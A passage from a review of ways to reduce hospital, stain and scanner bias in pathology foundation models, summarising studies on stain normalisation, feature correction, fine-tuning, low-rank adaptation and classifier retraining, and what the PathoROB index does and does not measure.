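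Developers can correct the images, the features, the foundation model or the data for the last layer. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues found that stain normalisation improved tumour detection when hospital and tumour were correlated, but accuracy stayed far below that of a model trained on the balanced set. It was still below chance when the training set was fully confounded. They recommend balancing the data across hospitals where possible.

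PathoROB also corrected the features after extraction, which considerably reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors without retraining the foundation model. But even combining stain normalisation with feature correction did not remove the differences in performance between centres.

More recent work fine-tunes the foundation model itself. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applies this approach to ten models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB index of every model tested by 0.05 to 0.37. The models that started lowest gained most, and scores tended to converge towards 0.9. The match between a patch's class and those of its nearest neighbours changed little by comparison, although it worsened for every model on one dataset.

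Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, instead train a small add-on to the network with strong image augmentation. They find fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features and conclude that the features may be more robust. The index measures which patches have similar features, not how well a fitted classifier performs at a new hospital, so a better index doesn't guarantee better diagnoses.

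The simplest correction is to retrain the classifier and leave the features unchanged. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on 14 types of soft tissue tumour. Even the best lost 6 to 10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a small number of externally stained slides to the classifier's training data substantially reduced this loss. This procedure is close to an oracle probe with few target labels. The result supports a prediction that Rosenfeld and colleagues made in 2022 but did not test, although it does so for pretrained pathology features rather than features learned by ERM.
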